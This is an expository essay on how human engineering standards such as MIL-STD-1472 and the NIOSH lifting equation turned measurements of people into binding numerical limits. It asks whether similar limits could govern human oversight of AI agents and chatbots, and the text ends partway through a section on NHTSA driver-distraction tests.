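# Human engineering standards as binding requirements for AI interaction safety

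## What human engineering standards are and which AI interactions they might govern

Human engineering, also called human factors engineering, is the practice of designing equipment to fit the abilities and limits of the people who use it. *MIL-STD-46855A*, a US Department of Defense standard on how military contractors organise such work, treats the two names as equivalent. Under its definition, equipment, tasks and workplaces must suit people's senses, perception and thinking as well as their size and strength. The aim is a system that performs well and safely with as little cost, staff and training as possible. A human engineering standard turns this knowledge into requirements for a product.

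The Department of Defense's main collection of human engineering requirements is MIL-STD-1472, which it has revised for decades. The September 2020 version, *Human Engineering* (2020), has 456 pages.

A provision on switches and knobs shows how such a document works. Under an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), a designer who expects operators to use a hand control without looking must either give it a recognisable shape or leave at least 125 mm between it and its neighbours. A driver who reaches for a switch while watching the road may miss it slightly. If the next switch is 125 mm away, the driver's hand touches bare panel instead of another control. The same edition permits gaps of 13 to 25 mm between different kinds of control that people can look at. Under this provision, the manufacturer has to design for inaccurate reaching rather than rely on operators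 to be careful, and an inspector can check the spacing with a ruler.

### Three ways to write one rule

The 125 mm gap is a design criterion, which is a requirement on a feature of the product, often stated as a number. A performance requirement applies to the result that people achieve with the product in a test. A process requirement obliges the supplier to carry out certain analyses, design steps or tests.

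The difference is easiest to see when one rule is written three ways. An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps (sending emails, editing files, spending money) without a fresh instruction for each. A buyer who wants people to be able to stop the agent could specify the stop control in any of the following ways. The figures are invented.

1. *Design criterion.* A stop button at least 15 mm wide shall remain visible on every screen while the agent is running, and one press shall halt the agent.
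2. *Performance requirement.* In a test with 40 people from the intended user group, at least 38 shall halt the agent within five seconds of its first forbidden action.
3. *Process requirement.* The supplier shall analyse how users would notice a fault and stop the agent, test the control with users, correct the problems that the test reveals, and give the buyer the records.

The design criterion has a long precedent in machinery. According to the trade magazine Machine Design, international standards require an emergency stop to work on a single manual action, be available at all times, and create no new hazard by stopping the machine. That last condition carries over to software, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished. In 1999 the Department of Defense also required emergency shutoffs to be within easy reach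 and banned any guard against accidental use that would keep the operator from acting in time.

These conditions are easy to check, but a stop button can meet all of them and still be useless if nobody watching the agent realises it is time to press it. The performance requirement above would expose that failure, because the five seconds include the time taken to notice the problem. That requirement is much harder to apply, though, because the result depends on who takes the test, how long they have been watching and how often the agent misbehaves. A supplier who chooses those conditions can considerably influence the score.

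The 2020 edition contains a requirement of this type. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022), a self-audit by the makers of a set of interface components for space software, reproduces the chapter on information systems clause by clause. One clause says that people must be able to complete standard, time-sensitive actions accurately and at least as fast as on the existing or predecessor system. This avoids the need to choose a number, and it works for a new radio that replaces an old one. It helps less with an AI agent, which often replaces a worker who did the job by hand, because there is then no earlier system whose stopping time could serve as a baseline.

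Process requirements suit cases where nobody yet knows what numerical limit to set. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* requires a contractor's task analysis to cover, among other things, the performance limits of the personnel, the probability and severity of human error, and the workload and attention problems that arise when people do several tasks at once. A buyer who reads such an analysis learns where the design is likely to fail. However, a supplier can complete and document every step and still deliver a button that users cannot find.

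### Binding words and binding documents

Standards writers use single words to distinguish obligations from recommendations. In the foreword to the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Military Systems, Equipment and Facilities* (1989), "shall" marks a binding provision, while "should" and "may" mark provisions that a contractor is free to ignore. The 2020 edition, as reproduced by Astro UXDS, uses both "shall" and "should" in one sentence on display character size. From the greatest expected viewing distance, characters shall cover at least 10 minutes of visual angle (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree) and should cover at least 15. For a reader 70 cm from the screen, the required minimum is about 2 mm and the recommended minimum is about 3 mm, so a contractor who delivers 2 mm characters has complied even if operators strain to read them.

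"Shall" has this effect only in a document that somebody has made binding. The weakest documents only give advice. According to its foreword, the Department of Defense's *MIL-HDBK-1908B*, a handbook of human factors definitions, is for guidance only, and a contractor need not comply with it even if an official cites it as a requirement.

A standard has more force as a contract term. MIL-STD-1472 binds a manufacturer when a purchasing office writes it into a contract, but the office rarely wants all of it. Selecting and adjusting the provisions for one contract is called tailoring. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-46855A* allows tailoring of individual paragraphs and even sentences, so that the buyer can impose what is essential without paying for the rest. Under the Department of Defense's *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012), the government should do the tailoring, and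 if it does not, the contractor should propose a tailored version for approval. Two suppliers working to MIL-STD-1472 may therefore have quite different obligations. The remedy for a breach belongs to the buyer, and an injured bystander is not a party to the contract.

Law is the strongest form of binding requirement because it applies whether or not the parties agreed to it. The 1999 edition contains an express provision that nothing in the standard overrides applicable laws and regulations unless somebody has obtained a specific exemption. The European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty of human oversight for AI.

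A requirement can be binding but very imprecise. In 1999 the Department of Defense ruled that the workload, time pressure and mental processing a design imposes "shall not exceed operator capabilities". Once in a contract, this requirement is as binding as the 125 mm one, but it contains no number or test, so a contractor and an inspector could argue indefinitely about whether a design meets it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with over 3,000 members, applies the same idea to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* states that systems that employ AI should not require operators to perform beyond human limits, and that developers "shall assume liability" for how their systems perform. Although this is worded like a binding standard, it is only advice, because the society cannot impose liability on anyone.

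### Three situations

AI interaction safety is the part of AI safety concerned with preventing harm that arises when working with an AI system requires more of a person than people can reliably do. For example, a model's wrong answer is a technical fault, but the interaction is also at fault if it relies on a person to catch the error when people in that position usually would not.

Military standards have long addressed human control of automated systems. Under the 1999 edition of one such standard, the operator must remain in command, stay involved, know what the automated functions are doing and be able to override them in an emergency, whatever the level of automation. With AI, it is hard to tell when the person assigned as operator can actually do these things.

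**An official checks an AI recommendation.** A benefits officer opens a claim, sees that an AI system recommends refusal, reads the file and signs. The relevant human limit is how well people can judge independently after seeing someone else's answer. If the arrangement exceeds that limit, a claimant loses money they are legally entitled to, and the officer's signature makes the error look like a considered human decision, which may be harder to challenge than a machine's.

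**A worker approves an AI agent's actions.** The agent pauses before each risky step and asks for permission. The limit is how many requests one person can read carefully and how likely they are to spot one bad request among many good ones. The harm is an action that nobody would have approved after reading the request properly, such as deleting a database or paying a fraudster.

The 2020 edition requires a system to get the user's acknowledgement before carrying out an entry with irreversible or potentially destructive consequences. This protects a person who makes a slip when typing a command, because they know what they meant and can compare it with what the screen shows. The provision can work badly when an AI agent issues the command, because the worker has no intention of their own to compare it with and has to work out from scratch whether the step is sensible, perhaps hundreds of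 times a day. A supplier who applied the provision to every risky step could comply with it but breach the general rule on workload as a result.

**A member of the public has a long conversation with a chatbot.** This differs from the other cases because the user has no set task and nobody has appointed them as a supervisor. The limits are on the user's ability to keep track of time, stop, and keep judging what the chatbot writes after hours of fluent, agreeable replies. The possible harms are to the user: lost sleep, dependence, a false belief that grows with each exchange, or, for someone in crisis, self-harm.

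Military designers also know a lot about their users that a chatbot company does not. Where a military trade has physical entry requirements, the 1999 edition bases the maximum force needed to operate equipment on the least demanding of those requirements, so the weakest person admitted can still do the job. A public chatbot has no comparable entry test. Its users can include children, people who are ill and people who have not slept, and a limit based on healthy adult volunteers may be wrong for the people who most need protection.

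### Automation bias, vigilance decrement and workload

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to act on a wrong recommendation, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Reviewers are right to accept correct recommendations, but those with this bias accept wrong ones almost as readily. HFES describes one way this happens. People anchor on the system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which favours confirmation. A benefits officer who sees "refuse" before reading the file does not read it with a fresh eye. More time with the file may not help much, but hiding the recommendation until the officer has formed a view might.

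Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare events as time on watch increases. It can affect even people who want to do well and know what to look for. A more reliable AI system is harder to monitor because its faults are rarer. HFES therefore wants the time allowed for a person to take over from a failing system to include the time needed to overcome lowered vigilance. For the worker approving an agent's actions, the natural remedies are shorter watches and rotation, but these would not help an officer who anchors on the first case of the morning.

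Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up in the time available. Some of it can be calculated. If reading a request properly takes two minutes, a worker who never pauses can review 30 an hour, and at 60 an hour has time for at most half the proper reading. The effort of keeping several unfinished matters in mind, or of switching between them, is harder to measure. Too little work is also a problem, because people monitoring a system lose attention when they have little to do. Overload is easy to mistake for automation bias, because the log looks the same whether a reviewer approves everything for lack of time to read or out of misplaced confidence. Training in critical thinking will not help if the problem is the number of requests.

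Each of these limits suggests a rule that would be easy to write, such as a cap on approvals per hour, a minimum share of seeded errors (known faults placed among real cases) that reviewers must catch, or a compulsory break in a long conversation. It is much less clear than it was with the switches that such rules would be good ones. Anyone can measure the gap between two switches, and a manufacturer who spaces them too widely loses only a little panel space. A cap on approvals raises wage costs or slows the work, and a forced break interrupts people who may have good reason to continue. The question is which of these human limits could become binding requirements on AI, in what form, and on what evidence.

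## How the US military standard was written and where its numbers came from

The history of MIL-STD-1472 shows that people have accepted uneven evidence as enough to make a human limit binding. Some of the standard's ideas go back to wartime experiments with pilots, while many of the numbers for knobs and levers in its 1970s editions go back to the judgment of three authors writing in 1956. A contractor could not tell from the text which provisions came from experiments and which from judgment, since both kinds use the word "shall".

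### Shape-coded controls

In 1942 Alphonse Chapanis, still a graduate student, became the first psychologist at the Army Air Force's Aero Medical Laboratory in Dayton, Ohio. According to the Association for Psychological Science, many B-17 bombers were crashing on landing, and Chapanis noticed that the switches for the landing gear and the wing flaps were identical and adjacent. Pilots extend the flaps to fly slowly and retract them after touching down. A B-17 pilot under stress could reach for the flap switch and retract the wheels by mistake.

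The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) describes a comparison that supported this diagnosis. On the C-47 transport, the landing gear and flap controls were further apart and worked differently, and its pilots did not pull up the wheels after landing. This suggested that the cockpit design was at fault, rather than careless pilots. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing gear lever and a small wedge to the flap lever, so that each felt like the part it moved. This virtually ended the confusion, and the two shapes became standard worldwide after the war.

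The problem was not limited to one bomber. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones published an analysis of 460 errors pilots had made with controls. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) later described putting Fitts and Jones's questions to drivers and computer users. The categories of control error carried over well to both groups, the categories for misreading instruments less so.

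After Chapanis's repair, designers still needed to know whether distinctive shapes help a pilot who moves to an aircraft with a different layout, and which shapes people can tell apart by touch. Fitts (1947) published experiments on both questions in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*.

Joseph Weitz studied the effect of changing the layout of controls. People sat at a mock-up column of levers, and the arrangement of a red and a green light on a panel told them which lever to pull. A wrong pull switched the lights off for two seconds. Once people had learned the task, Weitz moved the levers. In one experiment, some people had handles that differed in shape and colour, and others had identical handles. After the move, those with identical handles averaged about 33 errors over eight trials, and those with differing handles about 10. Weitz then hid the levers behind a screen, so that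 people had to find them by feel. Moving the levers now made both groups perform considerably worse, but people with shaped handles still made significantly fewer errors.

Weitz also tried changing the shapes while leaving the levers where they were, and performance barely suffered. The best protection is therefore to put each control in the same place in every aircraft, and to use shape coding when manufacturers cannot or will not do so. Time's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* reports that a copilot in a Constellation airliner reached for the flap lever where it would have been in a DC-4 and raised the wheels instead. A safety lock that should have kept the wheels down also failed. The aircraft dropped seven feet onto the runway and was damaged beyond repair, but the crew and 26 passengers were unhurt.

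William Jenkins tested which knob shapes pilots could tell apart by touch. In two studies of 40 pilots each, blindfolded pilots felt a knob for one second, then felt their way around a turntable of knobs until they thought they had found the same one. The first study used 25 shapes and the second 22, and each pilot took the test once bare-handed and once in a flying glove. Pilots picked the wrong shape between 12 and 22 percent of the time, and they made more errors with gloves on. They mostly confused shapes of the same family, such as those with corners and flat faces.

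Jenkins used these confusions to find groups of eight shapes that pilots rarely mixed up. The best group in the first study had produced six errors, and the best in the second had produced none. Any group chosen for its low error count will look good on the data used to choose it, so a follow-up was important. Jenkins took the best eight from the first study, added three shapes from a Navy cockpit design, and tested them on 30 pilots, who made nine errors in 1,080 comparisons. Jenkins recommended that the authorities decide which shape should go on which control and also standardise size, position, colour and method of operation.

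US aviation law now contains a rule of this kind. *Cockpit control knob shape* (1964), section 25.781 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires cockpit control knobs in large aeroplanes to match the general shapes in a figure, but not their exact sizes or proportions. It was amended in 1990 and was still in force in 2026. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Cockpit control knob shape* (2002), the parallel rule for small aeroplanes, covered the flap and landing gear knobs in almost the same words. Neither rule includes an error rate or a test with pilots. A manufacturer complies by matching the drawing, which the experiments justify. The 1999 military standard applies the same idea by offering a choice between a recognisable shape and a 125 mm gap.

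Even in the 1947 volume, some recommendations went further than the measurements. In another of its experiments, 20 blindfolded pilots tried to reproduce set pressures on a control stick. Their typical error was about 20 percent at 1 pound but only about 6 percent at 40 pounds. The volume recommended that pilots not have to use pressures below 5 pounds, and that the maximum be 30 or 40 pounds. The results support the lower limit, but the upper limit was based on the likelihood that pilots would tire if they often applied higher forces, and the experiment did not measure fatigue.

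### From missile contracts to one standard

The first general military standards for human engineering came a decade later, starting with missiles. Gerald Chaikin, who co-authored the 1965 study that led to MIL-STD-1472, reconstructed the sequence for the US Army Human Engineering Laboratory in *Human Engineering Design Criteria* (1978).

| Date | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | Air Force WDT Exhibit 57-8, revised in 1958 as AFBM Exhibit 57-8A | Apparently the first human engineering standard for use across several contracts; covered missile equipment |
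| November 1959 | MIL-STD-803 (Air Force) | Much the same text in the format of a military standard; covered ground equipment for aircraft, missiles and spacecraft |
| October 1961 | ABMA-STD-434 (Army) | Grew out of criteria for the Pershing missile; used body measurements of soldiers, including soldiers in arctic clothing |
| January 1964 | MIL-STD-1248 (Army) | Almost the same text as the 1963 revision of ABMA-STD-434 |
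| 1964 to 1967 | MIL-STD-803A, in three parts (Air Force) | Numbers in place of general wording; new parts on facilities and aerospace vehicles |
| February 1968 | MIL-STD-1472 (all services) | Merged the Army and Air Force standards and extended them to all military systems, equipment and facilities |
| May 1970 | MIL-STD-1472A | Revised body measurements and hundreds of small changes that users had asked for |
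| December 1974 | MIL-STD-1472B | More on strength, keyboards and electronic displays; body measurements of women and aviators |

Much of this work was copying. All eleven source documents behind MIL-STD-803 had already been used for the missile exhibit. The Navy never wrote a general standard, but two very detailed volumes for its Fleet Ballistic Missile were circulating while the other services wrote theirs. By the mid-1960s there were two overlapping sets of requirements. The 1965 study by Chaikin and Chaillet sought a minimum set of requirements that all three services could use. Its draft became MIL-STD-1472 after comments from the services and industry. The new standard cited 51 source documents, 39 of which its predecessors had already used.

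The drafters also replaced words with numbers where they could. The older text called for "sufficient" clearance around indicator lights, and in 1964 this became a minimum of 3/4 inch. The change made the provision much easier to enforce, because an inspector could now fail a panel for a gap of half an inch. Chaikin cites no experiment behind the 3/4 inch, so it is unclear whether the change also made the provision more accurate.

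Simplifying the numbers sometimes discarded information. ABMA-STD-434 had set different weight limits for different lifting heights, but the 1963 revision replaced them with a single limit. A single limit is easier to apply, but people can lift much less to shoulder height than to knee height, so it has to be too strict for low lifts or too lenient for high ones.

Revision C followed in May 1981 and revision D in March 1989. By then the standard had a section of about 30 pages on how people use computers, covering menus, prompts, error handling and response times. Revision E followed in 1996, revision F in 1999, revision G in 2012 and revision H, which is still in force, in September 2020. The foreword to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472F Human Engineering* (1999) refers designers to a companion handbook, MIL-HDBK-759, for data and preferred practices, so that advice can be kept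 separate from the binding document. The purpose clause of the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1472 Rev. G_CHG-1* (2019) includes human limits in the "total system design trade space", meaning that designers weigh them along with the other demands on a system.

### Tracing two provisions to their sources

A 1977 directive gave Chaikin a practical reason to study old editions. It told purchasing offices to impose only the minimum necessary requirements and to adjust those to each system, which they could not do sensibly without knowing what each requirement was for. Each standard listed its source documents together in one section, so finding the source of a particular number took some investigation. *Human Engineering Specifications and Standards* (Chaikin, 1976) had already presented the benefits and pitfalls of the standard to automotive engineers. The 1978 report traced two provisions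 to their origins.

MIL-STD-1472B required that all "removable or carried units designed to be removed and replaced" have handles or some other means of grasping them. A designer could read this as covering only units that maintenance staff swap for new ones, or as covering everything that comes out. Apart from a note about gloves, the wording was the same as in the Air Force's 1964 standard. The Army's MIL-STD-1248, however, had said that assemblies weighing more than ten pounds "should" have convenient handles. When the services merged their standards, they kept the Air Force wording and dropped the ten-pound threshold. A contractor with a two-pound unit and no room for a handle could use this history to argue for an exception, because weight had been one of the original reasons for the rule.

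In the second trace, Chaikin followed many of the numbers for controls back through both services' standards to *Design of controls* (Ely, Thomson and Orlansky, 1956), which the Air Force had issued as a preliminary draft of one chapter of a design guide. Its detailed recommendations began with a warning, in capital letters, that most of the values rested on the authors' own judgments and observations, not on published research. *Design of controls* offered the values as general guides for most normal operating conditions and added that other values might suit unusual environments better.

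Chaikin compared these recommendations with MIL-STD-1472B and found that the standard had followed them extremely closely, "in the form of requirements". The standard changed some values and added much new material, but it omitted the warning. A contractor in 1974 was therefore obliged to follow recommendations that three people had offered in 1956 as a reasonable starting point. The standard also omitted the limit on scope, which was arguably worse because it now applied to all military equipment, including equipment for the unusual conditions that the 1956 recommendations had excluded.

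Chaikin still thought the numbers had "withstood the test of time" and should be applied with some sense of proportion. If a control takes 31 pounds of force and the standard allows at most 30, a buyer should accept it rather than demand a redesign, because the excess is only about 3 percent of a round number that somebody estimated. But if the standard sets a minimum of two pounds, perhaps so that nobody moves the control by accident, a shortfall of one pound could well justify rejection, because the control has only half the intended resistance.

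People expected the same false precision when the standard went metric. Its editors rounded the converted figures, usually shifting them by a few percent, and received many complaints that they had not given exact equivalents to half a dozen decimal places. Chaikin thought the complaints unreasonable because the original figures were often round numbers themselves.

Chaikin also recommended checking old editions for copying errors between revisions and for values the drafters had compromised on to avoid disputes among users. A compromise value may be usable, but it reflects what several organisations would agree to, and a later reader could easily mistake it for a measurement of what people can do.

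### The 1980 review

Two years later the Army paid for a more critical examination. Woodson and Coburn (1980), in *Human Engineering Design Criteria for Modern Control/Display Components and Standard Parts*, reviewed the parts of MIL-STD-1472B on controls and displays. Their contract required them to check whether each "shall" was justified by its effect on users and on the system and by the basis for the requirement. They also had to cover newer hardware, test whether the numbers were correct, and find conflicts with other military standards, which led to repeated requests for waivers.

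Nine human factors specialists from companies including Boeing, Rockwell International and Westinghouse criticised the drafts. They had worked under the standard for years and knew where it was hard to apply. They also worked for firms that had to follow it. Chaikin chaired the three-service committee that provided documents and guidance for the review.

Woodson and Coburn's harshest findings concerned the data on human strength, which they called "highly suspect" in both MIL-STD-1472B and other military standards. The limits on how stiff a control could be came almost entirely from data on men. The reviewers could not simply add figures for women, because the existing studies of women's strength had conflicting results and often tested unsuitable populations.

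They also doubted whether the existing measurements addressed the right task. A table of the greatest force a person can exert on a pedal at various knee angles does not show whether a driver can push a brake through its full travel in a moving truck, in heavy boots, while startled or tired. Similarly, the limits for hand controls took no account of gloves, repeated use, or whether a person presses with a fingertip or the heel of the hand. Most of these criteria appeared to be "best estimated" from the hardware of the time.

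This last criticism is more serious than the charge of imprecision. If drafters base a limit on the controls already on sale, those controls will pass, but that doesn't show that people can operate them well. The reviewers saw the same practice in the provisions on cathode ray tube displays, where values came from particular designs, sometimes supported by a small study. They hired a radar expert to help with that section, and he admitted that he had probably learned more from the work than he had contributed.

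The design of aircraft instruments conflicted with the standard in major ways, but the standard left aircraft practice alone. Woodson and Coburn objected that it was unfair to hold one group of designers to good practice and let another do as they pleased, and that doing so implied the principles lacked solid support. They traced the resistance to engineers at Wright-Patterson, the air base that grew out of the airfield where Fitts had run his laboratory. They called for an open debate and a research programme to settle the matter.

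Woodson and Coburn had set out to find weakly supported requirements, but their own proposals show how hard it was to write better ones. Within a year, they had written new requirements on much the same basis as was used in 1956. According to a note at the front of their *Recommended Modifications to MIL-STD-1472B* (1980), many of the additions rest on the experience and consensus of experts because research data were not available. They also changed some existing numbers to remove conflicts with other standards, judging that the changes would not materially affect performance, and kept the exemption for aircraft flight control stations.

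Some of this new material was nonetheless plainly more useful than what it replaced. The old standard had a single sentence requiring feedback on whether a control had worked. The reviewers split this into three requirements. The operator should be able to tell that the control has moved, that the system is responding, and that it has finished and what state it is now in. They waived the second signal for non-critical functions that respond in less than about two seconds. These changes came from textbooks and the panel's comments, with no new experiment. Someone who presses "stop" on an AI agent needs the same three signals, because a button can light up even if the agent has not halted.

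### How far to trust the numbers

Chaikin concluded in 1978 that most requirements in MIL-STD-1472 came from "performance-oriented research and principles" and were suitable for use, provided that buyers imposed only what they needed. Woodson and Coburn wrote two years later that most of the limits on hand controls looked like estimates. The judgments are compatible because the first covers the whole standard, including body measurements and noise limits, while the second covers only hand controls. Neither is based on a count. Chaikin traced two provisions in detail, and a list of 142 source documents does not show that the research was sound, since the 1956 chapter was also on such a list. Both parties also had an interest in their conclusions, since Chaikin had helped to write the standard and Woodson and Coburn were contractors recommending further research.

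A number's survival from one edition to the next is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The number may last because it works, or because each new edition starts from the previous one. Of the 94 sources behind the 1974 edition, 34 predated MIL-STD-1472 itself. Manufacturers also build equipment to fit a limit, and the next committee can then look at that equipment and conclude that the limit is realistic. Survival is some evidence for a value when users would notice a bad one and complain, as they evidently did in 1970. It is much weaker evidence when the people a limit doesn't suit are absent from the workforce or blame their difficulty on their own weakness.

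The missing data on women matters more than the round numbers, because an error of 3 percent in a force limit will affect few operators, while a limit based on men alone can exclude a large share of the people who later have to use the equipment. Treating a figure such as 31 pounds as approximate does not correct that. The services responded slowly. The 1974 edition added body measurements of women, an amendment in 1976 added design provisions for female users where data existed, and another in 1978 added results from a new survey of Army women. The Department of Defense's 1989 edition applied to both sexes by default and listed different dimensions for equipment that only men would use. Its charts of arm and leg strength still came from male data, apparently with an adjustment for mixed crews.

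A rule-maker for AI would start much as the standard's writers did in 1956, with some relevant experiments and many gaps. Waiting for complete research before setting any number would have left the military without most of its limits on controls, and many of those were good enough. The avoidable mistake was dropping the warning. Woodson and Coburn's yellow pages had a column beside each proposed provision for its rationale and references. In such a column, a cap of 30 approvals an hour could carry a note that it was one committee's estimate for short requests in plain language, and a buyer whose staff review contracts would know not to rely on it.

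## How a measurement of people becomes a numerical limit

A committee has to take six steps to turn data about people into a numerical limit. The height of a doorway is a simple example.

1. *Name the failure to prevent.* People hit their heads on the frame.
2. *Choose a measure that predicts the failure.* Standing height predicts it well and is easy to measure.
3. *Measure the people who will use the product.* If basketball teams will use the building, data on the general public will mislead the designer.
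4. *Choose the share of people to protect.* A doorway as high as the average man is tall would hit about half of all men. A designer might decide to protect 99 percent of users, but no data on height can show that 99 is right and 95 is wrong.
5. *Add a margin.* People wear shoes and hats, and they bounce as they walk.
6. *State a test method.* The inspector measures from the finished floor to the lowest point of the frame. Otherwise a builder could measure before laying the carpet.

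The minimum height of a doorway is easy to set because a person's height almost entirely determines whether they will hit their head. No single measurement predicts back pain or a car crash that well, so committees have to use proxy measurements, and much of the judgment goes into choosing them.

### The NIOSH lifting equation

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, published an equation for safe lifting in 1981 and a revised version in 1991. The equation gives a recommended weight limit for a particular lift, with the aim of preventing low back pain caused by lifting with two hands. *Applications Manual for the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation* (Waters, Putz-Anderson and Garg, 1994) defines this limit as the load that nearly all healthy workers could lift for up to eight hours without an increased risk of such pain.

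The calculation starts with 23 kg, the limit for an ideal lift, and multiplies it by six numbers that are each 1 or less:

Recommended weight limit = 23 kg × HM × VM × DM × AM × FM × CM

In the table's example, a worker picks up a box at a height of 75 cm, with hands 40 cm in front of the ankles, and raises it 50 cm without twisting. The box has good handles, and the worker lifts at most once every five minutes for no more than an hour.

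| Multiplier | Formula | Example | Basis for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM, horizontal distance H from ankles to hands | 25 ÷ H | 0.625 | Force on the spine grows roughly in proportion to distance |
| VM, height V of the hands at the start | 1 − 0.003 × (difference between V and 75) | 1 | Experiments for high lifts, judgment for lifts near the floor |
| DM, vertical travel D | 0.82 + 4.5 ÷ D | 0.91 | People accept about 15 percent less weight on the longest lifts |
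| AM, angle A in degrees between the load and straight ahead | 1 − 0.0032 × A | 1 | A few studies, with reductions of 8 to 39 percent at 90 degrees |
| FM, frequency and duration | From a table | 1 | Weights people accept at up to 4 lifts a minute, energy use above that |
| CM, quality of grip | 1, 0.95 or 0.90 | 1 | Studies found reductions of about 7 to 11 percent without good handles |

Distances are in centimetres. The limit is 23 × 0.625 × 0.91, or about 13.1 kg. If the worker can stand closer, with the hands 25 cm from the ankles, the limit rises to 20.9 kg. If the worker instead makes the original lift four times a minute for most of a shift, the frequency multiplier falls to 0.45 and the limit to 5.9 kg. The lifting index is the actual load divided by the limit. A 20 kg box in the original example has an index of about 1.5, so the job needs redesign.

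### Where the 23 kg came from

Waters, Putz-Anderson and colleagues (1993), in *Revised NIOSH equation for the design and evaluation of manual lifting tasks*, explain how a committee of experts set these values. Because nobody had established how load relates to injury, the committee based the limit on three substitutes: the force on the spine, the energy a job requires and the weight workers find acceptable.

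The limit for the spine was 3.4 kilonewtons (kN) of compression on the lowest disc, roughly the weight of 350 kg. Researchers can hardly measure this force in a living person, so the committee relied on mathematical models of the body, tests on spines from cadavers and injury records. In one collection of 307 cadaver segments, the average crushing strength was 4.4 kN, so a limit set at that average would have allowed a force that breaks about half of them. Even at 3.4 kN, about 30 percent would fail if the strengths follow a normal distribution. In one field study, men whose jobs exceeded 3.4 kN had 40 percent more low back pain than the other men. The committee kept the 1981 limit of 3.4 kN, but NIOSH added that this might not protect the whole workforce.

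An error in one of the other injury studies shows why a rule-maker should check the numbers behind a limit. According to the published article, back problems were 18 times as common in jobs with forces of 4.5 to 6.8 kN as in jobs below 4.5 kN. NIOSH corresponded with the project's director and learned that the correct ratio was 1.5.

For repeated lifting, the committee limited energy use. It started from 9.5 kilocalories a minute, its estimate of the maximum lifting capacity of an average 40-year-old woman. The 1981 figure was 10.5, but it came from treadmill tests, which overstate how much energy people can put into lifting. Workers may use half of the 9.5 for up to an hour but only a third over a long shift. In this case the committee used an average, so about half of 40-year-old women have less capacity than it assumed. The committee argued that the multipliers would lower the final limit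 enough to compensate. NIOSH thought the baseline might still be too high, particularly for older workers.

The third kind of evidence comes from experiments in which workers choose the heaviest load they can handle repeatedly without straining themselves or becoming unusually tired. The committee required a load acceptable to 75 percent of women, which it equated with about 99 percent of men. An insurance study supported a threshold of this kind. About a quarter of the jobs it covered involved handling tasks that fewer than 75 percent of workers found acceptable, and those jobs accounted for half of the low back injuries. An injury was therefore about three times as likely in those jobs as in the others. However, what workers say they can tolerate may differ from what is safe, and they tend to choose too much weight when lifting more than six times a minute.

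The choice of 75 percent was a judgment about whom to protect. In a workforce with equal numbers of men and women, this criterion covers about 87 percent of people, which the committee rounded to 90, and nearly everyone it leaves out is a woman. NIOSH objected that the criterion did not treat the sexes equally, but was satisfied with the finished equation because the resulting limits were generally no higher than the weights that 90 percent of women had accepted in experiments. Its own comparison of 27 lifts largely supports this, since the limit is higher in only four of them, by 1 kg at most.

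The committee based the 23 kg figure on the weight women accepted and on the spinal limit. The 1981 equation had started from 40 kg, and most of the 17 kg reduction comes from a change in the definition of an ideal lift. The old equation assumed a load 15 cm from the ankles. The committee found that workers usually need at least 25 cm to keep the load clear of their bodies, and at that distance the old equation gave 24 kg. The remaining 1 kg reduction reflects newer data on women's capacity. Comparisons of limits from two standards have to account for such differences in definition.

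### Margin, scope and validation

The committee had no direct data on how much to reduce the weight for lifts near the floor. It chose a 22.5 percent reduction at floor level, the same as at shoulder height. For twisting by 90 degrees, it chose a reduction of about 30 percent, within the range of the few available studies. Where the evidence conflicted, it usually took the most protective value.

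Multiplying the reductions adds a further margin. For one sample lift, the spinal criterion alone would allow 24 kg and the acceptable-weight criterion 14 kg, but the equation gives 10 kg. However, nobody chose the size of this margin. It depends on how many features of the job are unfavourable, so some workers get much more protection than others.

Waters and colleagues specify how to take each measurement and list the conditions in which the equation does not apply, including one-handed lifting, lifting while seated, and temperatures well outside 19 to 26°C. MIL-STD-1472 had omitted the equivalent warning given in its 1956 source.

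In 1993 NIOSH acknowledged that its lifting equation had not been fully validated and that nobody knew how steeply risk rose with the lifting index. Some committee members believed that employers could select workers able to exceed an index of 1 without extra risk, but agreed that many workers would be at elevated risk above 3. The disagreement was partly about policy, because an employer can either change the job or exclude the people it would injure.

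Waters, Baron and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of the Revised NIOSH Lifting Equation*, compared back pain among workers in lifting jobs and in other jobs. The odds of having had low back pain in the past year were about 2.5 times as high for workers with a lifting index between 2 and 3 as for those who did no lifting, but about 1.5 times as high for workers with an index above 3. People who hurt their backs in the heaviest jobs had probably left, while the strongest workers remained. A committee that treated this sample as representative might wrongly conclude that adding weight made a hard job safer. The military's limits on control forces also relied on an unrepresentative sample, since most of the data came from men.

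In the 2021 edition of the Waters and colleagues manual, NIOSH's director wrote that further studies had validated the index as a measure of risk for most two-handed lifting. The International Organization for Standardization has also based its lifting standard, ISO 11228-1, on the equation.

### Two seconds and twelve seconds

Car dashboards are a harder measurement problem because the driver's attention matters more than any physical ability. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, publishes *Guidelines for Reducing Visual-Manual Driver Distraction*. They cover tasks, such as entering a destination, that require a driver to look at and touch a built-in device.

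In the main test, 24 people perform the task in a driving simulator while the tester records where they look. The sample includes six people from each of four age groups: 18 to 24, 25 to 39, 40 to 54, and 55 or older. At least 21 of the 24 must meet each of these conditions:

- Their glances away from the road last 2 seconds or less on average.
- No more than 15 percent of those glances last longer than 2 seconds.
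- The glances add up to no more than 12 seconds for the whole task.

If a task fails, the manufacturer should make it unavailable while the car is moving.

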